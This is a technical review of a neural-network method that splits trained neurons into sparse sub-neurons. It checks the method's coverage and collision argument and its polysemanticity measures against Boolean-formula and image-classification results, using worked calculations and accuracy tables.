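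Current hardware supports 2:4 sparsity, in which at most two of every four consecutive weights are non-zero. This pattern suits α = 2, because each group of four weights can be split evenly between two sub-neurons. On CIFAR-100 images encoded by CLIP, 2:4 masks gave nearly the same accuracy as unrestricted random masks. Kong and colleagues offer this as initial evidence of hardware compatibility, but they report no measured speed-up. The pattern would be a poor choice for the Boolean task as written, because the four variables of each clause are consecutive and a 2:4 mask would cut every clause in half. Reordering the inputs could avoid that.

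### Pruning, widening and sparse training from the start

FPE borrows from several older ways of changing a network's size. The most familiar is pruning, which starts with a large dense network and removes weights during or after training. The result may be as sparse and wide as an FPE network, but pruning requires training the large network first. FPE starts with a small dense network and never trains a dense network of the larger width.

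How well pruning works depends on the network's initial width. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) compares ways of finding "lottery tickets", sparse parts of a network that can be trained successfully on their own. With 16 hidden neurons, the sparse networks could lose accuracy visibly, especially when 75% of the weights were removed. With 128 to 256 hidden neurons, every selection method came close to the maximum accuracy. This is consistent with width mattering, but a wide network that loses 75% of its weights still keeps many more than a narrow one does, so the comparison does not separate the effect of width from that of the number of weights.

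Step 2 of FPE, which copies neurons, has a precedent in *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015). Their method widens a trained network by copying neurons with all their incoming weights and dividing the outgoing weights by the number of copies, so the wider network computes exactly the same function. Identical copies would receive identical updates, so Chen and colleagues recommend adding a little noise unless randomness in the training procedure already separates them. The *Incidental polysemanticity* post suggested the same operation for a single polysemantic neuron.

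FPE needs no noise, since the masks already make the sub-neurons different, but it gives up the guarantee that the network starts out as good as before. It also keeps the number of weights fixed, whereas widening the Boolean network from 8 to 16 neurons with Chen and colleagues' method would double its weights from 264 to 528. Their goal was to train a larger network faster. They tested the method on an image classifier in which most layers had 30% of the usual number of parameters. After widening to the standard size, it learned faster than a network widened with random weights and reached the same final accuracy as one trained from scratch. They concluded that the model's true size governs its final accuracy, but this doesn't settle whether "size" means weights or neurons.

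Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020) studied that question five years before FPE, in *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?* They widened networks, removed weights at random to keep the total constant, and then trained the networks with those weights still removed. Their main test used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Width here means the number of channels in the first layer.

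| Width | Dense: accuracy (weights) | Sparse: accuracy (weights) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 68.03% (11.7 million) | – |
| 128 | 70.22% (45.7 million) | 70.02% (11.7 million) |
| 181 | 70.91% (90.7 million) | 70.66% (11.7 million) |
| 256 | 71.89% (180.6 million) | 70.53% (11.7 million) |

At width 181, the sparse network achieved 91% of the dense network's gain over the baseline without any additional weights (calculated from the table). Its accuracy fell slightly at greater widths. Golubeva and colleagues found that test accuracy began to decline at about the same width as training accuracy, and they attribute the decline to connections becoming too sparse for training to work well. They ran most of the ImageNet experiments only once, although two cases they repeated varied by less than 0.1 percentage points.

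They also tried to gain width by placing narrow layers between wide ones, but this mostly failed to beat the original network. Extra neurons therefore do not help automatically, and it matters where their weights are taken from. At the time, standard hardware and software could not turn the sparsity into savings.

The explanation that Golubeva and colleagues propose makes no mention of features. They compare how similarly a network treats two inputs before training with how an infinitely wide dense network would treat them. For a network with d inputs, n hidden neurons and a share p of its weights present, the average squared difference is approximately

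(1/4d) × [¼(1/√p − 1)² + (d/n)(1 − 1/π²)].

The first term in the brackets grows as connections become sparser, and the second shrinks as neurons are added. With the number of weights fixed, np is constant and the best balance is at about p = √(np/4d). One experiment started from a dense network with 784 inputs and five hidden neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits. Calculating from the approximate formula gives an optimal p of about 4% for this network, and the best networks in the experiment had 3% and 6%. They reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with roughly 90% for the dense network.

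More recent work finds a similar effect in deep reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) removed weights at random before training on difficult tasks such as making a simulated humanoid walk. Large sparse networks outperformed smaller dense ones with the same number of weights. But networks of the default size, about 4.5 million parameters, got worse at high sparsity because they were not widened to make up for the removed weights. Ma and colleagues attribute the benefit to healthier training, including a better ability to keep learning as the data change.

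There are at least three explanations for why a wider, sparser network can do better with the same number of weights, and only Kong and colleagues' explanation involves features that share neurons. Their method differs from the other two in that it splits a trained network and keeps the masks disjoint. To test whether disjointness matters, they ran a version whose sub-neurons have the same number of inputs but choose them independently, so that some inputs reach several sub-neurons and others reach none. This version kept most of the gain in very narrow networks but did worse than the dense baseline in wider ones. That result supports dividing the inputs carefully, but the version also loses the information in any input that reaches no sub-neuron, which could hurt accuracy without any interference between features.

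## Clause coverage and clause collisions after a split

If splitting helps because fewer features share a neuron, we should be able to count the features that can share one before and after a split. Kong and colleagues do this in an appendix for splits that ignore the clauses. They argue that random masks almost always leave at least one sub-neuron able to compute each clause, and that very few sub-neurons can still compute two. They present the analysis as motivation for their experiments, not a complete theory. But their abstract calls reduced collisions "a primary driver" of the gains, so the argument is worth checking on their eight-clause example.

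### The argument for random splits

The analysis considers a formula with C clauses of k literals each, and m literals in total. The dense network has r neurons, each connected to all m inputs. The split produces αr sub-neurons, each connected to d = m/α inputs. The analysis assumes that each sub-neuron's inputs are chosen at random, independently of the clauses and of the other sub-neurons' inputs.

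A neuron covers a clause if it is connected to all k of the clause's literals. Coverage means only that the weights on those connections can be non-zero, not that the neuron has learned the clause. But a neuron that lacks one of the literals cannot compute by itself whether the clause is true, so Kong and colleagues require at least one covering neuron per clause.

A sub-neuron receives the first literal of a clause with probability d/m. If it does, it receives the second with probability (d − 1)/(m − 1), and so on. The chance that it covers the clause is therefore

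p = (d/m) × ((d − 1)/(m − 1)) × … × ((d − k + 1)/(m − k + 1)).

When m and d are large, every factor is close to 1/α, so p is about 1/αᵏ.

All αr sub-neurons miss the clause with probability (1 − p)^(αr), which is about e^(−r/αᵏ⁻¹) when p is small. The chance that at least one of the C clauses has no covering sub-neuron is at most C times this. Keeping that bound below a tolerance ε requires

r > αᵏ⁻¹ ln(C/ε).

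A collision is one neuron covering two clauses at once, counted separately for each neuron and each pair of clauses. In the dense network every neuron covers every clause, so there are rC(C − 1)/2 collisions. A sub-neuron covers a given pair only if it receives all 2k of their literals, which has a probability of about 1/α²ᵏ. Since there are α times as many neurons as before, the expected number of collisions changes by a factor of

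α × 1/α²ᵏ = 1/α²ᵏ⁻¹.

For α = 2 and clauses of four literals, this is 1/128. Collisions disappear much faster than coverage because a collision requires twice as many literals to end up in the same sub-neuron.

### The numbers for eight clauses and eight neurons

The main example has 32 literals in eight clauses, eight dense neurons and α = 2, so the split produces 16 sub-neurons with 16 inputs each. (Apart from the accuracies, the numbers from here on are calculated from the definitions above and are not findings of the paper.)

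For a 95% chance of covering every clause, ε is 0.05 and the condition requires 8 × ln 160, or about 41 neurons. The network has only eight. At that width, the bound on the chance of missing a clause is 8/e, or about 2.9. Because this is greater than 1, it is useless as a bound on a probability, but it also estimates the average number of uncovered clauses. The exact formula gives a slightly worse result because p is 0.051, not 1/16. On average, 3.5 of the eight clauses are uncovered, and the guarantee requires 49 neurons.

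The guarantee therefore doesn't explain why a random split helps at this size. The shortfall is even larger at α = 4, the other expansion factor in the Boolean experiments, where the guarantee requires 325 neurons and an eight-neuron network leaves 7.5 of the eight clauses uncovered on average. Clause length matters just as much. With α = 2 and eight clauses, the required width is 11 neurons for two-literal clauses and 650 for eight-literal clauses. The number of clauses has little effect, since doubling it adds only five or six neurons to the required width for four-literal clauses. Kong and colleagues generally find the largest gains in narrow networks, which are furthest from meeting the condition.

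The collision counts are also hard to reconcile with the results.

| | Dense network | Clause-aligned split | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Covering neurons per clause | 8 | 8 | 0.8 on average |
| Clauses with no covering neuron | 0 | 0 | 3.5 on average |
| Collisions | 224 | 96 | 0.5 on average |

In the dense network, each of the eight neurons covers all 28 pairs of clauses. In the clause-aligned split, each of the 16 sub-neurons receives four whole clauses and so covers six pairs, for a total of 96 collisions. For the random split, the approximate factor of 1/128 gives 1.75 collisions, while the exact probability gives 0.55.

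The clause-aligned split reached 99.4% accuracy, the random split 88.7% and the dense network 78.7%. Collisions alone do not explain this ranking, because the random split has by far the fewest. The clause-aligned split has nearly 200 times as many, but it keeps all the coverage of the dense network, since exactly one sub-neuron of every original neuron still covers each clause. Full coverage is not enough either, as the dense network has it and was the least accurate. Both quantities seem to matter, though three networks are too few to say how much weight each should have.

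The collision count can be misleading on its own at larger expansion factors. At α = 8, each sub-neuron would have four inputs and could not cover two clauses, so there would be no collisions. But only about one random split in 70 would cover even a single clause.

### Independent and disjoint masks

The analysis assumes that each sub-neuron draws its inputs independently, whereas FPE divides each original neuron's inputs among its sub-neurons, so they never share any. Kong and colleagues acknowledge this simplification, and it barely changes the result in the eight-clause example. With disjoint masks, the two halves of an original neuron cannot both cover the same clause, so the chance that one does is exactly 2p, or 10.1%. All eight original neurons then miss the clause with probability (1 − 0.101)⁸, or 42.6%, which leaves 3.4 clauses uncovered on average instead of 3.5.

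The expected number of collisions, as Kong and colleagues define it, is the same for disjoint and overlapping masks. Each sub-neuron has a random half of the inputs in both cases, and dependence between the masks does not affect an average over sub-neurons. The paper's control with overlapping masks did worse than FPE in all but the narrowest image classifiers, which Kong and colleagues attribute to disjoint masks reducing collisions. Since the expected number is the same, the difference must come from something else.

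The analysis also leaves out the pruning that follows the split. Pruning can only lower coverage further, though in the eight-clause example it removes at most eight incoming weights.

### Does each clause need a covering neuron?

The coverage argument assumes that some single neuron must be able to compute each clause. One way to test this is to calculate the accuracy of a network that recognises every covered clause perfectly and always misses the others. Half of the examples are true, and each of these contains a randomly chosen clause, so a network that missed 3.4 of the eight clauses would be wrong on about 21% of all examples. Its accuracy would be about 79%, well below the 88.7% that the random split achieved.

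That may mean the network also learned something about the uncovered clauses, but it could equally have had favourable masks. With only two clauses uncovered, the same calculation gives 87.5%, and roughly one random split in four leaves two or fewer uncovered. The training pseudocode keeps the best of five runs, so favourable masks are quite likely if each run draws new ones. Reporting the accuracy for covered and uncovered clauses separately would easily settle the question.

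In principle, a network can recognise a clause that no hidden neuron covers. Suppose one sub-neuron computes x₁ ∧ x₂ and another computes x₃ ∧ x₄, each giving 1 for true and 0 for false. If the output neuron adds these values with a bias of −1.5, its total is positive only when all four variables are true, so it computes the full clause x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄.

This stops working when the same division cuts two clauses. Let some sub-neurons receive x₁, x₂, x₅ and x₆, and the rest receive x₃, x₄, x₇ and x₈, where x₁ to x₄ form one clause and x₅ to x₈ the other. The output neuron's total is then F + G, where F depends only on the first group of inputs and G (which can include the output bias) only on the second. Write F₁₂ for the value of F when only x₁ and x₂ are true in its group, and likewise for the other pairs. For the formula to come out right, the totals must satisfy

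F₁₂ + G₃₄ > 0 and F₅₆ + G₇₈ > 0,

because each of these inputs completes a clause, and

F₁₂ + G₇₈ ≤ 0 and F₅₆ + G₃₄ ≤ 0,

because these inputs complete half of each. Adding the first two conditions makes the sum of all four terms positive, while adding the last two makes the same sum zero or negative. No choice of weights can satisfy both, however many sub-neurons there are in each group. One extra neuron that covers either clause is enough to resolve the conflict, since the network can then detect that clause directly and assemble the other from its halves. So a network can do without a covering neuron for some clauses but not, in general, for all of them.

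One covering neuron may also be too few. The networks that Adler and colleagues trained needed about 1.5 to 2 coding neurons per clause on average to avoid errors. A random split of the eight-neuron network provides only 0.8 covering neurons per clause, and not all of these will have the right signs to be coding neurons.

Adler and colleagues also saw no sign of a "plan B" in their networks once there was no longer room for the codes. Yet the random split did better than the dense network, even though it removes most of the possible codes and should have done badly if there was no plan B. The training examples in the two papers differ, and the dense network had found clear codes for only half of the clauses despite covering all of them eight times. Still, this result suggests that the random split's networks rely partly on something other than complete four-literal codes.

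### Overlaps that the collision count leaves out

The count also registers a collision only when a neuron receives all eight literals of two clauses, but a single literal from another clause can be enough to cause interference. Suppose the soft AND from the earlier example, which has a weight of 1 on x₁ to x₄, also has a weight of 1 on x₅. By this count, the neuron covers one clause and has no collisions. When x₁ to x₄ are true and x₅ is false, the weighted sum lies between 12 and 14.5. The sum lies in the same range when x₄ is false and x₅ is true instead, so no bias can separate inputs that satisfy the clause from inputs that miss it by one literal.

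A random split usually produces such partial connections. A sub-neuron with 16 of the 32 inputs receives some but not all of a given clause's literals 90% of the time, so it is partly connected to about seven of the eight clauses. A clause-aligned split has no partial connections. Training can shrink the unwanted weights in either network or make them negative, but it can do the same to the weights behind a full collision.

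A finer measure is the number of pairs of literals from different clauses that reach the same neuron. Each dense neuron has 448 such pairs, or 3,584 for the whole network. Each clause-aligned sub-neuron has 96, or 1,536 in total. In a random split, two literals both end up in a given sub-neuron with probability (16 × 15)/(32 × 31), which gives about 1,734 pairs in total. The three networks rank in the same order by this count as by accuracy. The random split reduces overlap by about half on this measure, whereas counting only complete overlaps gives a reduction by a factor of 128 or more.

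The dense network and the clause-aligned split each have 384 cases of two literals from the same clause reaching the same neuron, while a random split has about 186 on average. The random split separates pairs from the same clause as often as pairs from different clauses, which is a plausible reason it does worse than the clause-aligned split, even without considering collisions.

Complete overlaps are also a poor guide to interference on the training data. A true example starts with one complete clause and contains between four and eight other true variables. If each of these counts is equally common, the extra variables complete a second clause in less than 1% of true examples. Most of the interference in a neuron must therefore come from clauses that are only partly true, and a neuron can respond to part of a clause without covering it.

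### Collisions as a stand-in for conflicting gradients

Kong and colleagues count collisions because they expect them to make training harder. They argue that when one neuron covers several clauses, its weights receive conflicting updates, which makes it hard to learn a clean representation of any of them. They do not measure the conflict between updates.

Clauses in these formulas can conflict only indirectly, because each variable belongs to only one clause and so no two clauses use the same incoming weight. They do share the neuron's bias and outgoing weight. When the neuron is active, an example built around one clause also changes the weights on any other variables that happen to be true. These conflicts can occur even if the neuron covers no clause. For example, a sub-neuron that receives two literals from each of the eight clauses has no coverage and no collisions, but examples of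 all eight clauses can still push its bias in different directions.

The count is also hard to use as an explanation of learning, because it depends only on which connections exist. For the dense network, it stays at 224 throughout training. It would do so even if training found the solution with one neuron per clause and set every other incoming weight to zero, because the neurons could still use those connections. The count therefore measures how much interference the connections allow, not how much the trained network has. The edge-collision rate that Kong and colleagues measure in trained networks comes closer to measuring actual interference, because it is based on the connections that contribute to each clause's activations.

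Sharing does not obviously make training harder, either. Adler and colleagues suspect that training favours overlapping codes because there are more of them to find. If so, preventing overlap removes many of the solutions that training would otherwise reach. A split could still help by making the remaining solutions more accurate or easier to find, but we cannot tell from the collision count whether it does.

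## Measuring polysemanticity before and after a split on Boolean tasks

The collision count depends only on which connections exist, so training does not change it. Kong and colleagues also examine the weights and activations of trained networks, and they report in the abstract that clause-aligned splits reduce "polysemanticity metrics" and raise accuracy. The gain in accuracy is clear, but it is harder to tell whether the other metrics improve because the network learns cleaner features or because any split would change them.

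### Eight clauses in eight neurons

In the eight-clause case study, with α = 2 and 1,000 epochs both before and after the split, test accuracy was 78.7% for the dense network, 88.7% for the random split and 99.4% for the clause-aligned split. The random split therefore removed 47% of the dense network's errors, and the clause-aligned split removed 97%.

A network that recognised only the four clauses for which the dense network has clear codes, and rejected everything else, would be right on about 75% of the examples. Those codes could therefore account for most of what the dense network gets right. The clause-aligned split has clear codes for all eight clauses, while the codes in the random split are more fragmented across neurons. Kong and colleagues conclude that having several features share a neuron hurts the dense network.

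Since these accuracies may each be the best of five runs, the sweeps described below give a better idea of the typical gain.

### The measures on a two-neuron example

All the measures can be worked out by hand for a network with two clauses, x₁ to x₄ and x₅ to x₈, and two neurons. The examples, ceilings and predictions from here on are calculated from the definitions and are not findings of the paper. Both neurons have a weight of 1 on all eight variables and a bias of −11.5. A clause-aligned split divides each neuron into one part with x₁ to x₄ and one with x₅ to x₈. A bad split divides each neuron into one part with x₁, x₂, x₅ and x₆ and one with the other four variables. By the earlier inequalities for F and G, no weights can compute the formula after the bad split.

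The Gram matrix of the original network has the value 2 everywhere, so it doesn't show which variables share a clause. After the clause-aligned split, the entry is 2 for variables in the same clause and 0 for variables in different clauses. If the variables are listed clause by clause, the 2s form square blocks along the diagonal, which is the pattern Kong and colleagues look for. The bad split also produces blocks, but each contains half the variables from each clause.

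Feature capacity turns such overlaps into one number per feature. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* defines the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where wᵢ lists the weights from feature i to each neuron and the sum includes i itself. The value is 1 if the feature overlaps with no other and falls towards 0 as overlaps grow. For a clause, wᵢ can be the average of the weight vectors of its four variables. In the original network both clauses then have w = (1, 1), so each has a capacity of 2²/(2² + 2²) = ½. There is also a statistical reading. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, Cᵢ is the share of variance that a simple linear readout of feature i explains.

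Cosine similarity compares neurons instead of features. It is the inner product of two neurons' incoming weight vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and Kong and colleagues average it over all pairs of neurons. The two original neurons are identical, so their similarity is 1. After either split, two of the six pairs of sub-neurons have identical weights and the other four share no inputs, so the average is ⅓.

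The edge-collision rate is the only measure that uses activations. For each test input, Kong and colleagues identify the satisfied clause and trace the connections that contribute to the activations. The rate is the share of connections that at least two clauses use. Since each variable belongs to one clause, the first clause can use a connection from x₅ only if x₅ happens to be true, or near but not exactly zero, when that clause is satisfied and the neuron fires.

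The last two measures ask whether the clauses can be recovered from the Gram matrix. The k-means algorithm sorts its rows into groups of similar rows. Pairwise agreement is the share of variable pairs on which the groups and the clauses agree, either by putting the two variables together or by keeping them apart. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for chance:

ARI = (S − E)/(M − E).

Here S is the number of pairs that are together in both groupings, E is the number expected by chance, and M is the average number of pairs together in a grouping. The index is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0 for chance. After the bad split, 12 of the 28 pairs are together in the clauses, 12 in the groups and 4 in both, so E is 12 × 12/28, or about 5.1, and the index is −0.17.

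| Measure | Original network | Clause-aligned split | Bad split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total feature capacity | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean cosine similarity | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Edge-collision rate | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Pairwise agreement | no groups to find | 100% | 43% |
| Adjusted Rand index | no groups to find | 1 | −0.17 |

(The edge-collision rates count only true variables and assume a large test set in which each input completes one clause.)

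The clause-aligned split improves every measure without any training. The bad split improves cosine similarity by the same amount, even though it makes the task impossible.

The measures can also miss a real improvement. In the earlier example of a Gram matrix that separates the clauses, the second neuron has −1 on x₅ to x₈. The clause directions are then at right angles, so total capacity is already 2, cosine similarity is 0 and clustering recovers both clauses, even though both neurons are polysemantic. A clause-aligned split makes all four sub-neurons monosemantic but leaves these values unchanged. Capacity and clustering depend only on the Gram matrix, and rotating the feature directions relative to the neurons does not change it. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* explicitly leaves this kind of polysemanticity aside. Because the Gram pictures, capacities and clustering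 scores all come from the same Gram matrix, they are not independent pieces of evidence.

Capacity also fails to distinguish negative overlaps from positive ones, because it squares them. In the toy model for which capacity was developed, neurons square their inputs, and capacity captures the entire effect of interference on the loss. The Boolean networks instead use ReLU and a bias, and some of their negative weights prevent misfires, so a higher capacity won't necessarily make them more accurate.

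### Varying the neurons and the clauses

For the sweeps, Kong and colleagues returned to their usual 25 epochs before and after the split, with α = 2 or 4 and five runs per setting. They report relative improvement, the gain in accuracy divided by the dense network's accuracy.

With eight clauses, the improvement shrank as the dense network got wider. Clause-aligned splits consistently did better than random ones, and random splits often beat the dense network. With eight neurons, the improvement grew as clauses were added and began to level off at around 16. When clauses and neurons increased together, the gains persisted. Kong and colleagues take this as a sign that splitting helps most when many features share few neurons, up to a point where even the split network cannot separate them.

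The decline with width is partly due to measuring improvement relative to the dense network's accuracy. A dense network with 70% accuracy can improve by at most 43%, and one with 90% accuracy by at most 11%. In a variant with a learned embedding, for which raw accuracies are available, the relative gain from a Gram-guided split fell from 11% at 4 neurons to 3% at 32, but the share of errors it removed rose from 27% to 36%. So in that variant, the relative gain fell because wider networks had fewer errors left to remove, not because splitting became less effective.

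The plateau is harder to explain. Kong and colleagues give a single figure of about 16 clauses. A limit of one clause per sub-neuron would match that figure for α = 2, where eight neurons become 16 sub-neurons, but it would put the plateau at 32 clauses for α = 4.

A shortage of weights does not explain it either, at least according to Adler and colleagues' estimate of jℓ/(16k) coding neurons per clause. Each new clause in this sweep adds four new variables, so ℓ = 4k and the estimate is j/4, which is 2 for eight neurons regardless of the number of clauses. In the other sweep, which varies the number of neurons, the estimate drops below 2 in networks with fewer than eight neurons.

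Adding clauses also increases the number of true variables in a true example, from 8–12 with eight clauses to 32–48 with 32 clauses. Each neuron in the dense network therefore receives many more signals from partly true clauses. The clause sweep varies the number of features and the number of active inputs together, and either could make the task harder.

### Feature capacity and its ceiling

Kong and colleagues report total capacity, the sum of Cᵢ over all features, for networks that started with eight neurons. The total can't exceed the number of features, because each capacity is at most 1. It also can't exceed the number of neurons, as *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* proves. The ceilings below assume one feature per clause and α = 2.

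| Clauses | Dense: total (ceiling) | Clause-aligned | Random | Ceiling for both splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.90 (3) | 2.74 | 2.78 | 3 |
| 6 | 2.91 (6) | 5.48 | 5.27 | 6 |
| 8 | 3.94 (8) | 6.98 | 6.85 | 8 |
| 10 | 4.82 (8) | 7.85 | 7.83 | 10 |
| 15 | 5.58 (8) | 10.79 | 10.90 | 15 |
| 20 | 5.81 (8) | 13.07 | 12.00 | 16 |
| 25 | 6.22 (8) | 14.21 | 15.00 | 16 |
| 32 | 7.70 (8) | 16.87 | 13.80 | 16 |

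Up to eight clauses, the dense and split networks have the same ceiling, so the comparison is fair in this respect. The rise from 3.94 to 6.98 at eight clauses (32 literals) is large compared with the reported spread of about 0.4 for each figure. Beyond eight clauses, the split networks have a higher ceiling by construction. At 15 clauses, the clause-aligned total is nearly twice the dense total, but the split network reaches 72% of its ceiling and the dense network 70%.

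The last row cannot be right as it stands, because its total of 16.87 exceeds the maximum of 16. The table does not state the expansion factor, and a factor of 4 would raise that maximum, but it would not explain the dense figure, which Kong and colleagues report as 7.699 ± 1.029 over five runs. If no run can exceed 8, five runs with that average can have a standard deviation of at most 0.67. Either the row contains an error or the calculation differs from the published definition.

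The result at eight clauses also depends on the definition of capacity. The capacity paper gives an alternative definition, under which the total equals the number of independent directions among the features' weight vectors. Eight clauses in eight neurons would normally already have eight independent directions, so the dense network would score 8 and a split could not improve on it. The paper leaves open which definition is more useful for realistic models.

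Part of the rise comes from the masks alone. A clause-aligned split keeps each clause's weights together, so the length of the clause's weight vector doesn't change. But two clauses that shared a neuron end up in the same sub-neuron with probability 3/7, because each sub-neuron receives four of the eight clauses. Masking therefore reduces the expected squared overlap between two clauses to 3/7 of its previous value if their overlaps have random signs across the eight neurons, and to 3/14 if the overlaps all have the same sign and size. Applied to a dense network in which every clause has the average capacity of 0.49, these factors give total capacities of about 5.6 and 6.6. Masking could thus produce between half and most of the rise to 6.98, and training would account for the rest.

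### Cosine similarity falls without any learning

The effect of the masks on cosine similarity is easier to calculate. If two neurons, A and B, are each split into α parts, the parts of each add up to the original neuron. The inner products between all parts of A and all parts of B therefore add up to A · B, regardless of which inputs each part receives. If the parts of each neuron are equally long, each part is 1/√α as long as the original, and the average cosine over the α² pairs is exactly 1/α of the original cosine.

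Parts of the same neuron share no inputs, so their cosine is 0, which lowers the average a little further. For h original neurons, masking multiplies the mean cosine similarity by

(h − 1)/(αh − 1).

With eight neurons and α = 2, the factor is 7/15.

| Clauses | Dense | Predicted from masking alone | Clause-aligned | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.332 | 0.155 | 0.230 | 0.243 |
| 6 | 0.382 | 0.178 | 0.173 | 0.219 |
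| 8 | 0.291 | 0.136 | 0.150 | 0.171 |
| 10 | 0.257 | 0.120 | 0.137 | 0.146 |
| 15 | 0.275 | 0.128 | 0.145 | 0.142 |
| 20 | 0.303 | 0.141 | 0.108 | 0.113 |
| 25 | 0.312 | 0.146 | 0.134 | 0.144 |
| 32 | 0.262 | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.108 |

At eight clauses, the drop expected from masking alone is larger than the drop either split achieved. The same is true of nine of the ten split results up to 15 clauses. From 20 clauses on, all six results are below the predicted value, by between 1% and 24%, so training may have separated the neurons a little further. But the figures are noisy. The dense value at eight clauses is 0.291 ± 0.230, a spread larger than the difference between the dense and split networks.

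The prediction is approximate, because real parts differ in length and pruning removes a few weights. The dense figures also come from networks that trained for all 50 epochs, whereas the masks were applied after 25.

To separate the effect of the masks from what the network learns afterwards, one could calculate capacity and cosine similarity immediately after masking and pruning, and again after further training. Only the change between the two would be due to learning. Applying the same masks to the dense network after its full 50 epochs, without retraining it, would show how much the additional dense training matters. Both controls need only networks the experiment already produces. Kong and colleagues report neither, and compare the finished split networks with the finished dense ones.

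### Do the measures predict accuracy?

Kong and colleagues fitted straight lines relating the improvement in accuracy to the changes in capacity and cosine similarity. They found strong correlations and regard them as "mechanistic insight" into why the method works. But the points in these regressions come from networks of different widths. Narrow networks have the most errors to remove and also show the largest changes in the measures. Width alone could produce these correlations, even if capacity had no effect on accuracy.

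A stronger test would hold the width and the formula fixed and ask whether networks with higher capacity are more accurate. The two kinds of split allow a rough version of this test, and in it higher capacity does not seem to go with higher accuracy. At eight clauses, the clause-aligned and random splits have nearly the same total capacity (6.98 ± 0.43 and 6.85 ± 0.57), but their accuracies in the case study were 99.4% and 88.7%. The case-study networks trained for much longer than those in the sweeps, but clause-aligned splits were more accurate in the sweeps too, even though the random split has the higher capacity at 3, 15 and 25 clauses.

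Kong and colleagues noticed that random splits score about as well as clause-aligned ones on both measures. They infer that dividing the neurons helps even when the division ignores the task. This inference fits the advantage of random splits over the dense network, but not the further advantage of clause-aligned splits. Coverage could plausibly explain that further advantage. Capacity reflects how distinct the clauses' weight vectors are, and two clauses can have very distinct vectors even if no sub-neuron receives all four literals of either.

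### Tracing connections and recovering the clauses

The edge-collision rate and the clustering scores come from a separate sweep with ten runs per setting. Kong and colleagues found that clause-aligned networks generally had lower edge-collision rates than dense ones, and had higher pairwise agreement and a higher adjusted Rand index in every setting. The dense networks' clustering scores rose toward those of the clause-aligned networks as neurons were added, probably because wide networks have enough neurons to represent every clause well.

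Pairwise agreement is a weak measure for this task. Eight clauses of four variables give 496 pairs of variables, only 48 of which are in the same clause. A random division into eight groups of four agrees with the clauses on about 83% of pairs. The adjusted Rand index is more informative because it corrects for chance agreement.

Neither score can show that a clause-aligned network learned the clauses, because the masks already contain them. Suppose a dense network has a weight of 1 on every connection, so that every entry of its Gram matrix is 8. If each neuron then divides the clauses between its two parts independently and at random, the entries stay at 8 within a clause and fall to about 3.4 on average between clauses. K-means could recover all eight clauses from this network, even though it had learned nothing about them. Random splits are a better test because their masks carry no information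 about the clauses. Kong and colleagues include them in the sweep but base their conclusions on the clause-aligned networks.

The edge-collision rate depends on how large a contribution must be to count, which the description doesn't specify. This threshold matters because false variables have values between 0 and 0.5, so nearly every non-zero connection into an active neuron contributes something.

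Kong and colleagues call these analyses "preliminary but promising evidence" rather than a full interpretability study. They add that the gap between dense and clause-aligned networks is consistent in direction but not extreme in every setting. The gap may be small partly because of how the edge-collision rate is defined. The rate counts a connection used by two clauses the same as one used by eight, so a split that reduces the number of clauses per neuron from eight to four can leave the rate unchanged.

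## Splitting when the true features are unknown

A clause-aligned split needs a formula that specifies which inputs belong together. Photographs have no such formula, so Kong and colleagues look for groups of inputs in the weights of the trained dense network and compare a split along these groups with a random split. The two perform equally well on almost every task. Both clearly beat the dense network when it is very narrow, but the advantage nearly disappears when it is wide.

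### Clustering inputs in place of clauses

In the image experiments, an input is either a pixel or one of the 512 numbers that CLIP computes from a picture. The Gram split clusters the inputs that the dense network treats alike and uses each cluster in place of a clause.

However, the Gram matrix of a narrow network contains little information. Its row for input i depends only on the weight vector wᵢ, which has one entry per hidden neuron. FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes, has 784 pixels per picture. In a network with three hidden neurons, the clustering can use only three numbers per pixel, however many features the pictures contain. A wider network provides more information for the clustering but gains less from a split.

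A deeper problem is that the features may not correspond to disjoint groups of inputs. Each clause in the Boolean task has its own four variables, but a sleeve and a trouser leg can cover the same pixels, and a concept in CLIP's output is probably a direction across many of the 512 numbers. When features share inputs, any division of the inputs into disjoint groups will split some features across groups.

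A random split may make features harder to tell apart within a single sub-neuron. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically overlap by 1/√512, or 0.044. On the 256 inputs that a sub-neuron receives at α = 2, they typically overlap by 1/√256, or 0.063. (This is a calculation, not a finding of the paper.) If CLIP's features are like random directions, any benefit has to come from having more sub-neurons, because the features overlap more in each sub-neuron than in its parent.

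### Accuracy by width

Each accuracy below is an average over ten runs. In the Boolean rows, a learned embedding (an extra layer of weights without a ReLU) mixes the variables before they reach the hidden layer. ImageNet-100 is a random selection of 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.2 million training images.

| Task | Neurons before the split | Dense | Gram split | Random split |
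|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight clauses, learned embedding | 4 | 70.3% | 78.2% | 76.3% |
| Eight clauses, learned embedding | 8 | 80.2% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Eight clauses, learned embedding | 32 | 91.6% | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| FashionMNIST, pixels | 3 | 63.5% | 79.1% | 79.8% |
| FashionMNIST, pixels | 10 | 85.2% | 86.2% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 4 | 32.7% | 50.8% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 16 | 69.7% | 72.7% | 72.8% |
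| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 128 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet-100, CLIP | 3 | 38.5% | 59.5% | 60.3% |
| ImageNet-100, CLIP | 16 | 88.6% | 89.1% | 89.2% |
| ImageNet-1k, CLIP, five layers | 6 | 13.0% | – | 13.9% |
| ImageNet-1k, CLIP, five layers | 16 | 46.9% | – | 47.0% |

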